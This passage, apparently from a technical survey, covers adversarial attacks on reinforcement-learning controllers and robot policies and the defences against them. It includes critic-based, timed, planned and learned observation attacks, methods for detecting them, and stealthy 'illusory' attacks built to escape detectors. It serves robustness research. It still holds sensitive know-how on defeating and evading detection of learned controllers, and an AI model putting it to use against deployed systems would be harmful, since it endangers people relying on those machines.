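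Suppose the scalar system has exact readings, a cost of $x^2 + u^2$ per step and random pushes with variance 1. The controller with the lowest average cost, 1.95, has $k = 0.79$ and a worst-case gain of 2.15. At $g = 2$, the attacker adds a push of 1.2 times the state the system was heading for, and the best controller against this attack has $k = 1.0$. Its average cost is 6% above the minimum, and its worst-case gain is 1.77. The most robust controller possible, with $k = 1.2$, lowers the gain only a little further, to 1.56, and its average cost is 25% above the minimum.

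For larger systems, Lee and colleagues bound the extra average cost from both sides. Both bounds shrink as $1/g^4$ when $g$ is large, so doubling $g$ cuts the extra cost to about a sixteenth. The upper bound also rises when the controller has little influence over some direction of the state (poor controllability), and the lower bound rises when disturbances strongly affect the loop under the average-optimal controller. In a two-state test system, the command moved only the second state, which moved the first through a coupling $\rho$. As $\rho$ shrank, the gap between the ordinary and the robust controller grew.

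They also simulated a linearised Boeing 747 under three kinds of disturbance. Under purely random noise, the average-optimal controller did best, with the robust one close behind. When the mean of the noise drifted slowly, or when the worst-case attacker was added, the robust controller did best. Its win against the attacker is no surprise, because it was designed for an attacker with exactly that budget. Its win under drifting noise is better evidence of robustness, because it was not tuned to that disturbance.

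An attack on the sensors is harder to analyse. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extend the problem to a controller that must estimate the state from readings the attacker can disturb. The controller no longer has a simple formula, because the same disturbance now both corrupts the estimate and raises future costs. They give a method that alternates between the two parts of the problem and works well in practice, but they know of no algorithm that provably converges to the solution.

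Their main example is a cart and pole watched by a camera that measures only the horizontal position of one point on the pole. If that point is near the top, the measurement depends strongly on the pole's tilt. If it is lower, the measurement mostly reflects the cart's position, and the robust controller has to give up more average performance. They then ran their linear controllers on the full nonlinear cart and pole, with a little random noise and no attacker. The robust controller still had a clearly lower cost than LQG, and the gap widened as the measured point moved down the pole. Designing for an attacker had also protected the controller against errors in the linear model. An older design that mixes average and worst-case goals did about as well.

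The theory is better at predicting which systems will have a steep trade-off than at estimating the size of that trade-off. In a one-state estimation problem, the lower bound followed the true gap closely, but the upper bound was too high by several orders of magnitude.

### Early errors and late errors

Robots that follow written instructions are highly nonlinear, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues derive a bound for them with the same structure as the scalar recursion. They compare two runs that start from the same state. In the first, the robot follows the attacker's altered instruction. In the second, a reference controller takes the robot to the outcome the attacker wants. Let $\Delta_k$ be the distance between the two runs' states at step $k$, and let $e_k$ be the difference between the action the attacked policy takes at step $k$ and the action the reference controller would take in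 that same state.

They assume that small causes have limited effects: a change in state alters the next state by at most $L_s$ times as much, a change in action by at most $L_u$ times as much, and a change in state alters the reference controller's action by at most $L_\star$ times as much. Then

$$\Delta_{k+1} \le \alpha\,\Delta_k + L_u\,e_k, \qquad \alpha = L_s + L_u L_\star$$

and applying this $K$ times, starting from $\Delta_0 = 0$, gives

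$$\Delta_K \le L_u \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha^{K-1-k}\, e_k$$

With $K = 20$, the first action error counts $1.1^{19} \approx 6.1$ times as much as the last if $\alpha = 1.1$, and about a seventh as much if $\alpha = 0.9$.

If the sum in the bound is smaller than the margin around the attacker's target, the attack is certain to reach the target. A large sum doesn't protect the user, because the actual distance can be much smaller than its upper bound. Scoring an altered instruction on recorded images from a normal run is flawed because the bound depends on the errors $e_k$ in the states that the altered instruction leads to. Those states differ from the recorded ones after the arm's first slightly different reach.

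The bound can greatly overstate the weight of an early error. In the scalar system with $k = 0.4$ as the reference controller, $L_s = 1.2$, $L_u = 1$ and $L_\star = 0.4$, so $\alpha = 1.6$. Over 20 steps the bound gives the first error a weight of about 7,600, while the true weight is $0.8^{19}$, or 0.014. The formula adds the controller's reaction to the system's growth, although the controller counteracts that growth. Since $\alpha$ is never smaller than $L_s$, the bound can't show that feedback absorbs errors in any system that, like this one, diverges without control. Using a single constant for the whole reference loop, here 0.8, would fix this, but for a robot arm someone would have to measure that constant.

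### Where linear theory stops

The motor limit was one example of behaviour that a worst-case gain can't describe. Neural policies nearly always have bounded outputs, so an unstable machine usually has some state beyond which no policy can recover. A gain measured near the upright position doesn't show how far away that state is. The gain can be even less informative when the policy chooses from a few fixed actions. For example, an arbitrarily small error reverses the full force at the point where the cart-pole agent switches between its two pushes.

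Contact with objects causes similar jumps in the physics. A gripper that closes a millimetre further left may miss the rim of a bowl and leave the bowl on the table instead of lifting it. An $L_s$ large enough to cover such jumps would make the tracking bound useless. Contact can also limit errors. A peg that has slid into its hole stays there even if the arm wobbles a little.

The initial assumption that the sensor error is at most 0.1 is hard to justify for a camera, because the attacker's budget limits the changes to the pixels, not the error the network produces from them. Suppose the policy's estimate of the state were a weighted sum of 28,224 pixel values (four frames of 84 by 84), with weights averaging 0.001 in size. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument implies that a change of 0.01 in every pixel could then shift the estimate by 0.28. In a real network the shift varies from image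 to image, and control theory does not provide a value for it, so finding out how large it can get requires attacking the network.

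## Attacks on what the agent observes

The first attacks on game-playing policies, in 2017, reused an attack on image classifiers almost unchanged. Later attacks aim to reduce the agent's return, choose the most damaging moments to strike, or plan over the whole run. They can do far more damage with the same perturbation budget, so a policy that withstands a simple attack may still be easy to defeat.

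### The chosen action as a label

Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the policies with three algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN) estimates $Q$ for each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C) train a network to output a probability for each action. They applied FGSM to every frame, treating the policy's preferred action as the correct label.

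A DQN policy outputs a single action, which a tiny change to the pixels almost never switches, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore converted the $Q$ estimates into probabilities to compute the gradient, but the policy still selected actions by its usual rule.

With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the attack often cut the return by half or more. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the altered frame would round the perturbation away. Such a change is invisible to people, but an attacker could not make it with paint or a sticker and would have to alter the numbers after the computer has converted the image for the network.

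Huang and colleagues also tried concentrating the same total change in only a few pixels. The input has 28,224 pixel values, so at $\epsilon = 0.001$ the total change allowed is about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. For a given $\epsilon$, this version of the attack did the most damage. In one Pong frame, it added a fake ball below the real one.

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, independently ran the same kind of attack on an A3C policy for Pong and compared it with random noise. The noise had little effect when its maximum was 0.02 and badly hurt the policy at 0.05, whereas FGSM succeeded at 0.001.

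They also tested how often the attacker has to act. Perturbing only every tenth frame didn't work well. But computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the next nine worked as well as computing one for every frame. This isn't very surprising, since Pong frames a fraction of a second apart look much alike, but it gives the attacker ten times as long to compute each perturbation.

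### Aiming for a harmful action

FGSM in this form pushes the policy away from its preferred action without checking whether the replacement is any worse. An attacker with an estimate of $Q$ can aim for a bad action directly. Many algorithms train such an estimate, called a critic, alongside the policy. Pattanaik and colleagues published an attack in 2018 that follows the critic's gradient, and Zhang and colleagues found an error in it. Their corrected version repeats the step

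$$s^{k+1} = \Pi_{B(s^0)}\left(s^k - \eta\, \nabla_{s^k} Q(s^0, \pi(s^k))\right)$$

where $s^0$ is the true state, $s^k$ is the false reading after $k$ steps, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the reading back into the allowed set. The original used $Q(s^k, \pi(s^k))$, which is the value of the action in a world where the false reading is true. The policy does choose its action from the false reading, but the action takes effect in the true state, so the first argument has to stay at $s^0$.

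In the scalar system from the previous section, an attack that uses the original gradient can help the controller. Suppose the machine is 1 unit from its target and the controller has a gain of 0.4. Without an attack, the next deviation is $1.2 - 0.4 = 0.8$. The attacker can shift the reading by 0.1, and for simplicity $Q$ is minus the sum of the squared deviations now and at the next step. The corrected gradient lowers the reading to 0.9, so the controller pushes too weakly and the next deviation is 0.84. The original gradient raises the reading to 1.1, because $Q$ would be lower if the machine really were 1.1 units away. The controller then pushes harder and the next deviation is 0.76, which is smaller than it would be without an attack.

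The corrected attack still depends on the critic, which may be inaccurate. The policy doesn't use the critic when it runs, so an attacker who has only the finished policy may not have a critic at all. Some popular algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), never learn $Q$, only the state value $V$. Searching for a false reading with a low $V$ repeats the original mistake, because $V$ then measures how bad the false state would be.

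Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that don't depend on the training critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the reading that shifts the action furthest:

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \left(\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\right)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \left(\pi(s) - \pi(\hat s)\right)$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the policy's average action, for example a set of motor torques, and $\Sigma$ describes the random variation the policy adds to it. A shift in a motor that normally varies little therefore counts for more. The gradient is zero at the true reading, where the difference is at its minimum, so the search has to add random noise to start. MAD needs only the policy, but like any count of changed actions, it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

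The other attack, Robust Sarsa, trains a new critic by observing the finished policy at work. It minimises

$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i, a'_i) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \left(Q(s_i, \hat a) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right)^2$$

where $s'_i$ and $a'_i$ are the next state and action. The first sum is ordinary value learning: the estimate for one step should equal the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next. The second sum penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty. Such a jump is often an error in the critic, and an attack that followed it would chase an action that does no real harm.

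Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks in 2020 on simulated robots trained with PPO and no defence. With a budget of 0.075 on normalised readings, the one-legged Hopper's return fell from 3,168 to 2,915 under random noise, 1,799 under the critic attack, 1,505 under MAD, 779 under Robust Sarsa and 734 under a combination of the last two. The two-legged Walker2d would have seemed robust if tested only with the critic attack and MAD, which lowered its return from 4,620 to 4,589 and 4,469, but Robust Sarsa cut it to 914.

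DQN policies were easier to break. A ten-step PGD attack with a pixel budget of 1/255 lowered an undefended Pong policy's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. On Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 0. At this budget, an attack that only tries to change the agent's preferred action is enough to break the policy.

All these attacks treat each step separately, as does a later one from Wang's *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022). This attack tries to minimise the expected return without access to the training environment, and Wang reports that it lowers Atari returns more than existing attacks do.

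### Choosing the moment

An attacker who wants to avoid detection may perturb only some of the steps. For a run of 500 steps there are $2^{500}$ possible selections, and the effect of each attack depends on the earlier ones, so nobody can search them all. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* uses a shortcut. It attacks only when the gap between the policy's most and least preferred actions,

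$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s),$$

exceeds a threshold. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far away, and it grows as the ball approaches the paddle. In the paper's illustration, a perturbation at step 25 has no effect on the score, while one at step 84 sends the paddle down instead of up and it misses the ball.

At the chosen steps, the attacker pushes the policy towards its least preferred action. It computes the perturbation with the slower, optimisation-based method from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* and stops once the largest pixel change is below 0.007. On average over five games, attacking a quarter of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking every step.

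Kos and Song instead attacked when the policy's own value estimate exceeded 1.4, which means the policy is probably about to score. This timed attack perturbed about 120 frames per game and was much more effective than their attack on every tenth frame, which perturbed about 125.

Neither rule measures exactly what an attacker needs to know. A high value shows that the agent is in a good situation, but the situation may stay good whatever the agent does next. The gap between preferences is a better measure, but for DQN policies it depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. *Tactics* converts the $Q$ estimates into probabilities with a softmax, so for two actions whose estimates differ by $D$, the gap is $\tanh(D/2)$. A difference of 0.1 gives a gap of 0.05. Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise that gap to 0.46 without changing the game. The attacker therefore has to set the threshold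 separately for each victim.

*Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) restricts the attacker further, to changing only part of each selected frame. The attacker can query the policy but can't see its internals.

*Tactics* also describes the attack that lures an agent to a chosen state. The attack needs a model that predicts future video frames from a sequence of actions, which the attacker can train without knowledge of the victim. At each step, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target. The attacker repeats the sampling around those sequences for several rounds to produce a plan, then perturbs the current frame to make the victim take the plan's first action. The attacker plans again from the next frame, because the perturbation may have failed.

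The method worked less well on Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the video model predicted them poorly. In all five games, the targets were states that a random sequence of actions had reached. The high success rates on the other three games therefore show that the attacker can steer the agent, but not that it could steer the agent to a rare state chosen for being disastrous.

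### Planning over the whole run

The luring attack needs a target. Finding the worst outcome without one requires a calculation that covers every later step, and the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) supplies it. In full, an SA-MDP consists of $(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$: the states, the actions, the allowed false readings for each state, the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Let $\tilde V(s)$ be the victim's expected return from state $s$ when the strongest attacker acts at every step from then on. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy $\pi$,

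$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\right]$$

This is the attacker's Bellman equation. The minimum is over the false reading $\hat s$, which the attacker chooses. When there are few states, the solution is easy to compute by starting with any guess for $\tilde V$, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

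The Bellman equation uses $\tilde V(s')$, the value of the next state if the attack continues, while the critic attack uses the ordinary $Q$, which assumes that the attack stops after the current step. Suppose a robot has three ways home. Its usual route has a return of 100, a detour has 90, and a path along a ledge has 99, since the robot normally walks along ledges without trouble. The critic attack chooses the detour because it has the lowest return, and this reduces the robot's return by 10. An attacker who uses the Bellman equation chooses the ledge, because the equation accounts for a second false reading that will make the robot step off it.

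The calculation has the same form as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem because the victim's policy doesn't change. To the attacker, the victim is just another part of the physics. The attacker's states are the true states, its actions are the false readings, and its reward is minus the victim's. The next state has probability

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\, p(s'|s,a)$$

which depends only on the current state and the attacker's choice. That is exactly what an ordinary Markov decision process requires. It follows that some best attacker needs only the current state, with no memory of earlier ones, and that standard algorithms can look for it.

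If the victim has memory of earlier readings, its next action also depends on that memory, so the attacker's state must expand to include it. If the attacker may perturb only 125 steps, the state must expand to include how many remain. The defender faces a harder kind of problem because the policy never observes the true state.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* solves the attacker's problem exactly on a small grid with one target square and several traps. Without an attack, the agent goes straight to the target. The attacker can only report a square next to the true one, but the planned attack repeatedly sends the agent into a trap. The agent's policy is a lookup table with no approximation errors, so a better neural network wouldn't remove this weakness.

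### Learning the attack

A table won't work for a robot with 111 continuous readings, so the paper uses a second neural network as the attacker. Later work calls this method SA-RL. At each step, the attacking network receives the true state and outputs a change to it. The program clips the altered state to the perturbation budget and passes it to the victim, which acts on it. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, and PPO updates the attacker from batches of these steps. The attacker needs no gradients from the victim, but it needs the true state, the reward and a great many runs against that particular victim.

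On the simulated four-legged robot Ant, Robust Sarsa reduced the return from 5,687 to 268, while SA-RL reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk the wrong way. The paper calls these attackers "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network may miss the best attack, so the true worst-case return may be lower than the measured one.

SA-RL is hard to scale to images because its attacker has to choose a value for every pixel, which means 28,224 numbers for a typical Atari input, and trial and error is a slow way to find a good combination. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, which splits the job in two. Changing the observation in a state is equivalent to replacing the policy's action probabilities in that state, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. One component, the director, therefore uses reinforcement learning to learn which way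 to push the action probabilities. The other, the actor, uses the victim's gradients to find a perturbation that pushes them that way.

For a victim that always takes its top-rated action, the director simply names an action $\hat a$, and the actor solves

$$\max_{\tilde s \in B(s)} \left( \pi(\hat a|\tilde s) - \max_{a \neq \hat a} \pi(a|\tilde s) \right)$$

This is the same problem as making a classifier output a chosen label. For a victim that samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director chooses a direction, such as more left and less right, and the actor shifts the probabilities as far in that direction as the perturbation budget allows.

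The expected return from a state is the average of the action values, weighted by the action probabilities. If shifting some probability from one action to another lowers the return, shifting more lowers it further. The attacker therefore loses nothing by considering only the largest possible shifts, and Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with a perfect actor, yields the strongest attack possible. In practice, the actor searches by gradient and may miss a perturbation that exists.

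They tested the attacks on undefended policies. The table gives average returns, with the strongest result from any of the older step-by-step attacks in the fifth column:

| Victim | $\epsilon$ | No attack | Random noise | Best step-by-step | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong (DQN) | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner (DQN) | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
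| Seaquest (DQN) | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Hopper (PPO) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| HalfCheetah (PPO) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (PPO) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On the Atari games, SA-RL did little better than random noise, although it had as many training steps as PA-AD. Its formulation includes the strongest attack, but training never found it. An optimality proof does not limit how long the search will take, so a failed SA-RL attack on an image-based policy is poor evidence that the policy is robust.

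The abstract of *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* claims that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks, but the paper's own results contradict this. SA-RL was stronger on HalfCheetah, and on Seaquest PA-AD was only marginally ahead of the best step-by-step attack. PA-AD also requires the victim's weights, which SA-RL doesn't. But its result on Ant shows why a learned attack can't establish the worst case. SA-RL had reduced the victim's reward to −872, which looked like total failure, and PA-AD reduced it much further with the same perturbation budget.

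The Pong result comes from a budget about 20 times smaller than one brightness step. With a budget of one full step, Zhang and colleagues had already used ordinary PGD to reach −21, the lowest possible score, so a better attack could not improve on it. Planning matters most when the budget is small or the victim is hard to disturb.

### Attacking without the victim's weights

Huang and colleagues also tested FGSM perturbations computed on a substitute policy for the same game. In the easier version, the attacker knows the victim's training algorithm and network design but not its random starting weights. In the harder version, the substitute is trained with a different algorithm.

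The attacks weakened as the attacker knew less about the victim, but in most games even attacks computed on a substitute policy trained with a different algorithm significantly reduced the return, particularly at larger perturbation budgets. Attacks that changed a few pixels by a lot were nearly as effective with such a substitute as with the victim's own weights. This may be partly because those pixels can form a fake ball, and any policy that has learned Pong responds to it as it would to a real one.

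In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, Korkmaz (2022) computed a perturbation for one random frame of one game and added it to every frame of a different run. She then tried it on other games and on policies trained with other methods. In every test, she kept the perturbation small enough that random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

Korkmaz measured the damage on a scale where 0 is the normal score and 1 is the score from choosing the worst action in every state. She computed the perturbations with a method that favours changing few pixels. A single perturbation from the same game caused damage of between 0.52 (TimePilot) and 1.0 (Pong). Perturbations from a different game caused between 0.31 and 0.99, while random noise never caused more than 0.08. The results depended heavily on how she computed the perturbation. With the optimisation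 method from the timed attack, perturbations from other games still caused damage above 0.9 on Pong and RoadRunner, but below 0.04 on BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

In JamesBond, reusing one perturbation did far more damage than computing a new one for each frame (0.61 against 0.10). The reused perturbation kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while the new perturbations caused a different wrong action each time. Similarly, a steady error did more damage than an alternating one to the low-gain scalar controller.

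Training against attacks didn't remove the shared weakness. A perturbation computed from an ordinary CrazyClimber policy scored 0.546 against a RoadRunner policy trained to resist attacks, and 0.659 against a similarly trained Pong policy. Korkmaz concludes that the games contain features that are useful for playing but easy to disturb, and that policies learn these features regardless of the algorithm used.

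The evidence that the policies share weaknesses is strong, but the reason is less certain. The tested policies are all variants of DQN that receive Atari frames in similar form, so some of the shared weakness could come from the networks or the image processing. The same pattern appeared in several DQN designs, which makes a quirk of one design an unlikely cause. Comparing DQN with a very different kind of network would be a better test.

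An attacker can compute a perturbation that works on every frame before the game begins. During play, the attacker then needs neither the victim's current observation nor time to compute a gradient, so the objection that some attacks are too slow to run in real time doesn't apply.

### Spending the budget on selected readings

Newer attacks are designed to improve the search. They include *WMAttack*, from 2026, and two methods from 2025 that learn which of a robot's readings are worth changing.

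Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards. The robot swerved a little but still arrived when the attacker spread its perturbation budget evenly over all the readings, but it ran into hazards and never reached the goal when the attacker concentrated the same budget on readings from the front. Their attack, STAR, learns where to concentrate the perturbations. It also rewards the attacker for a close statistical link between its perturbations, the states and the victim's actions, which is meant to drive the victim into a wider range of states, including vulnerable ones. They report that STAR outperforms existing attacks.

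Concentrating the attack on a few readings helps only if one limit covers all readings together. Suppose a robot has 100 readings and the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed 1. The attacker can change every reading by 0.1, or only four of them by 0.5. If each reading has its own limit, as in most of the experiments above, changing one reading less doesn't let the attacker change another more. Leaving unimportant readings unchanged may then make the attack harder to notice, but it can't make the strongest possible attack any stronger.

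The second method is AGMR, which the same group describes in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025). It changes the readings by

$$\epsilon \left[\beta M(s) + (1-\beta)(1-M(s))\right] \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s J)$$

where $J$ measures how far the action moves from the original one. The learned part is the mask $M(s)$, which is 1 for readings it classes as critical and 0 for the others. The number $\beta$ divides the effort between the two groups:

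$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = \frac{g_1}{g_1+g_0}$$

Here $g_1$ is the size of the gradient in the critical readings and $g_0$ is its size in the others, each adjusted for the number of readings. The fraction $f$ lies between 0 and 1, so this formula keeps $\beta$ between 0.5 and 0.73, although the paper describes $\beta$ as approaching 1 when the critical readings dominate. Critical readings therefore receive at most 73% of $\epsilon$, and the others receive at least 27%.

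The paper reports that AGMR lowers rewards and walking speeds more than earlier attacks and causes more falls. But AGMR can plan less freely than SA-RL because its attacker chooses only which readings to change, and the direction of each change comes from a gradient that moves the current action away from the original. If the most damaging plan requires the robot to take its usual action for a few more steps, as it might when the robot is walking toward a ledge, AGMR's attacker can't leave the readings unchanged and wait.

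## Whether the agent can notice the attack

Most of the attacks so far limit how far each false reading may be from the truth, but don't require successive readings to be consistent with each other. An agent that remembers its earlier readings and actions can check whether they are.

### Evidence in the sequence

A controller's next reading should follow from its last reading, its last command and the physics of the machine, whereas the successive pictures given to an image classifier are mostly unrelated.

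In the one-state system from the section on feedback, the state grows by 20% per step before the command $u_t$ takes effect. If the sensor reports $y_t = x_t + d_t$, the gap between the new reading and the predicted one is

$$r_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - (1.2\,y_t + u_t) = d_{t+1} - 1.2\,d_t$$

Engineers call this gap the residual. A sensor error that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1 leaves a residual of 0.22 at every step, while a constant error of 0.1 leaves only 0.02. If random disturbances to the machine typically produce residuals of 0.05, the alternating error stands out at once, so the most damaging attack on the high-gain controller is also the easiest to notice. The constant error's residual is too small to notice in a single reading, but after about 56 steps the average residual is three standard errors from zero.

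### Comparing with a prediction

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents a detector of this kind for Atari games. A network predicts the current frame from several earlier frames and the actions the agent took. The policy computes action probabilities for both the predicted frame and the observed one, and the detector adds up the differences between the two sets. If the total exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted frame instead.

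The detector compares actions rather than pixels, so a slightly blurred prediction does no harm unless it changes the action the agent would choose. The earlier frames may also contain perturbations, but Lin and colleagues argue that these have little effect on the prediction network because they were designed to fool the policy.

A detector based on frame prediction was tested in five games, with half the frames attacked using FGSM and two stronger methods. It compared favourably with three detectors that look at one image at a time. Agents using the method also kept good scores when a large share of the frames was under attack, while agents that chose a random action after each alarm did not. In Pong, detection got worse as the frame predictions became less accurate, so the method needs an environment that a network can predict well. The attacker in these tests didn't know about the detector.

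### Testing the policy's sensitivity

A second approach needs no memory and no model of the game. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, nudge the observation slightly and measure how the policy responds. (They describe their method as the first to detect attacks in deep reinforcement learning, although Lin and colleagues' detector is six years older.)

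Let $J(s)$ be the loss against the action that the policy currently prefers. The test takes a small step $\eta$ along the signs of the gradient and compares the new loss with a straight-line prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s+\eta) - \left[J(s) + \nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\right]$$

On ordinary frames $\mathcal{L}$ is usually negative, meaning the loss curves downwards. To make an attacked frame, the attacker searches for a nearby point where the loss for some wrong action is low. If the search ends at a local minimum, the loss can't curve sharply downwards there, so $\mathcal{L}$ should be higher. Real attacks don't always reach a local minimum, but $\mathcal{L}$ was higher for all six that Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tried. The detector flags a frame when $\mathcal{L}$ is too many standard deviations from its average in an unattacked run.

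They set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary frames. Across seven Atari games, it caught at least 99.4% of FGSM frames and between 71.3% and 98.8% of frames from the optimisation-based attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They then added a penalty for high $\mathcal{L}$ to this attack and accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of its effect on the policy. Detection fell to between 38.1% (Seaquest) and 84.9% (RoadRunner).

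At 15 decisions per second, the rate in Lin and colleagues' experiments, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every seven seconds. Requiring three flags in ten frames before sounding an alarm would reduce this. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the alarm would sound in only about one in 9,000 unattacked windows, and it would still catch 80% of the windows in which the Seaquest attacker perturbed every frame. The real gain would probably be smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors are unlikely to be independent.

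### Cleaning the observation

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, leave the trained policy unchanged and put two networks in front of it. The first network learns to reconstruct sequences of normal readings. When any reading differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold, the second network estimates the true readings and passes its estimates to the policy.

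To train the second network, Xiong and colleagues recorded normal runs, attacked the recordings and taught the network to recover the originals, so collecting the data didn't require any robot to fall. They trained it only on attacks that shift the action or lower a critic's estimate, but also tested the defence against attackers that learn or plan over several steps.

On Hopper, a learned attacker cut the return of one policy to 267, and the defence raised it to 2,814. The defence was weakest on Ant, where the critic attack still limited one defended policy's return to 1,042. Without an attack, the defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their original return, even though the detector wrongly flagged up to 5% of normal readings.

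Attacks that targeted the policy and both networks together lowered the defended return by at most a further 28%, and in one case the return rose by 63%. Xiong and colleagues attribute such increases to the difficulty of fooling several networks at once, some of them random. But an attacker who knows about a defence can still use the old attack, so a higher return means the search failed to find the strongest attack. The true worst-case return is probably lower than these figures.

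### Illusory attacks

All three defences rely on attacked observations looking different from normal ones. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, whose limit on the statistics of the observed sequence came up earlier, make similarity part of the attacker's problem. Let $\rho$ be the probability distribution of the observations and actions in an unattacked run, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attack $\nu$. The attacker solves

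$$\min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \kappa$$

where $R$ is the victim's return. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. An attack that satisfies the constraint is illusory. If $\kappa = 0$ and the attack still changes some observations, it is a perfect illusion, and no test on the agent's own observations and actions can do better than guessing.

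Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step task to illustrate how staying hidden limits an attacker. In a version with simple rewards, a machine leans left in a third of runs and right in the rest, and the controller receives a reward of 1 for the correct push and 0 for the wrong one. An attacker who always reports the opposite lean cuts the average return from 1 to 0, but the controller then sees a left lean in two thirds of runs instead of one third. To keep the proportions unchanged, as a perfect illusion must, the attacker can misreport every left lean but only half of the right ones, which gives a return of 1/3. If the machine leaned left in only 1% of runs, a perfect illusion could fool the controller in at most 2% of them. If it always leaned right, no perfect illusion would exist.

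In the cart-pole task, the starting state is drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, which makes a perfect illusion possible. The attacker first reports the mirror image of the true state. It then simulates how the mirrored cart would respond to each of the agent's pushes and reports the result, while the real pole falls.

Replay attacks, which *A Moving Target Approach for Identifying Malicious Sensors in Control Systems* (2016) lists among the known stealthy attacks, use old readings instead. A controller could expose a replay by varying its pushes at random, because the recorded readings would not respond to them. The same test would not expose the simulated cart, which would respond correctly.

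If the pole always started one degree to the right, the attacker would have to report that angle first to avoid detection. The simulator's physics has no randomness, so every later report would also have to match the truth, and a perfect illusion would be impossible. The same applies if the attack begins after the controller has seen one true reading of the full state.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained illusory attackers by reinforcement learning. The training penalised each false reading for its distance from what the physics predicted, given the previous false reading and the agent's action. The victim's detector used a learned model of the dynamics and accumulated evidence over the run, with a target of 3% false alarms per run. The table gives average returns, with the share of runs that the detector flagged in brackets:

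| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

SA-RL and the learned illusory attack each had a perturbation budget of 0.2, while the perfect illusions had a budget of 1. Staying hidden reduced the learned attack's damage by about a third compared with SA-RL on three tasks, and hardly at all on CartPole. The reduction varied much more for perfect illusions, which did 16% as much damage as SA-RL on Hopper.

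The 0% detection rate on HalfCheetah is suspiciously low, because even a perfect imitation of normal runs would set off false alarms in about 3% of them, or roughly 30 of the experiment's 1,000 runs. The learned attack evidently produced readings that were too regular, and a detector that also flagged unusually low anomaly scores might have caught it. Franzmeyer and colleagues tuned the limit on detectability to this detector, so the result doesn't show that the attack would escape others.

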